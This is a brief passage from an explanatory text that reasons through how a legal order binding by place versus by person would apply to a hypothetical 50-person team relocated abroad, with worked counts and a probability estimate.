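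If the whole 50-person team from the earlier example had moved abroad, an order that applied by place would bind none of them, while one that applied by person would bind the 20 US citizens and any permanent residents. If ten of the other 30 held green cards, the order by person would bind 30 people, or 60% of the team. If the ten sole specialists were a random selection from the team, it would bind about six of them, with about a 1 in 56,000 chance of binding none. The remaining staff could lawfully continue, but they would have to replace the bound specialists unless those specialists were willing to break the law.
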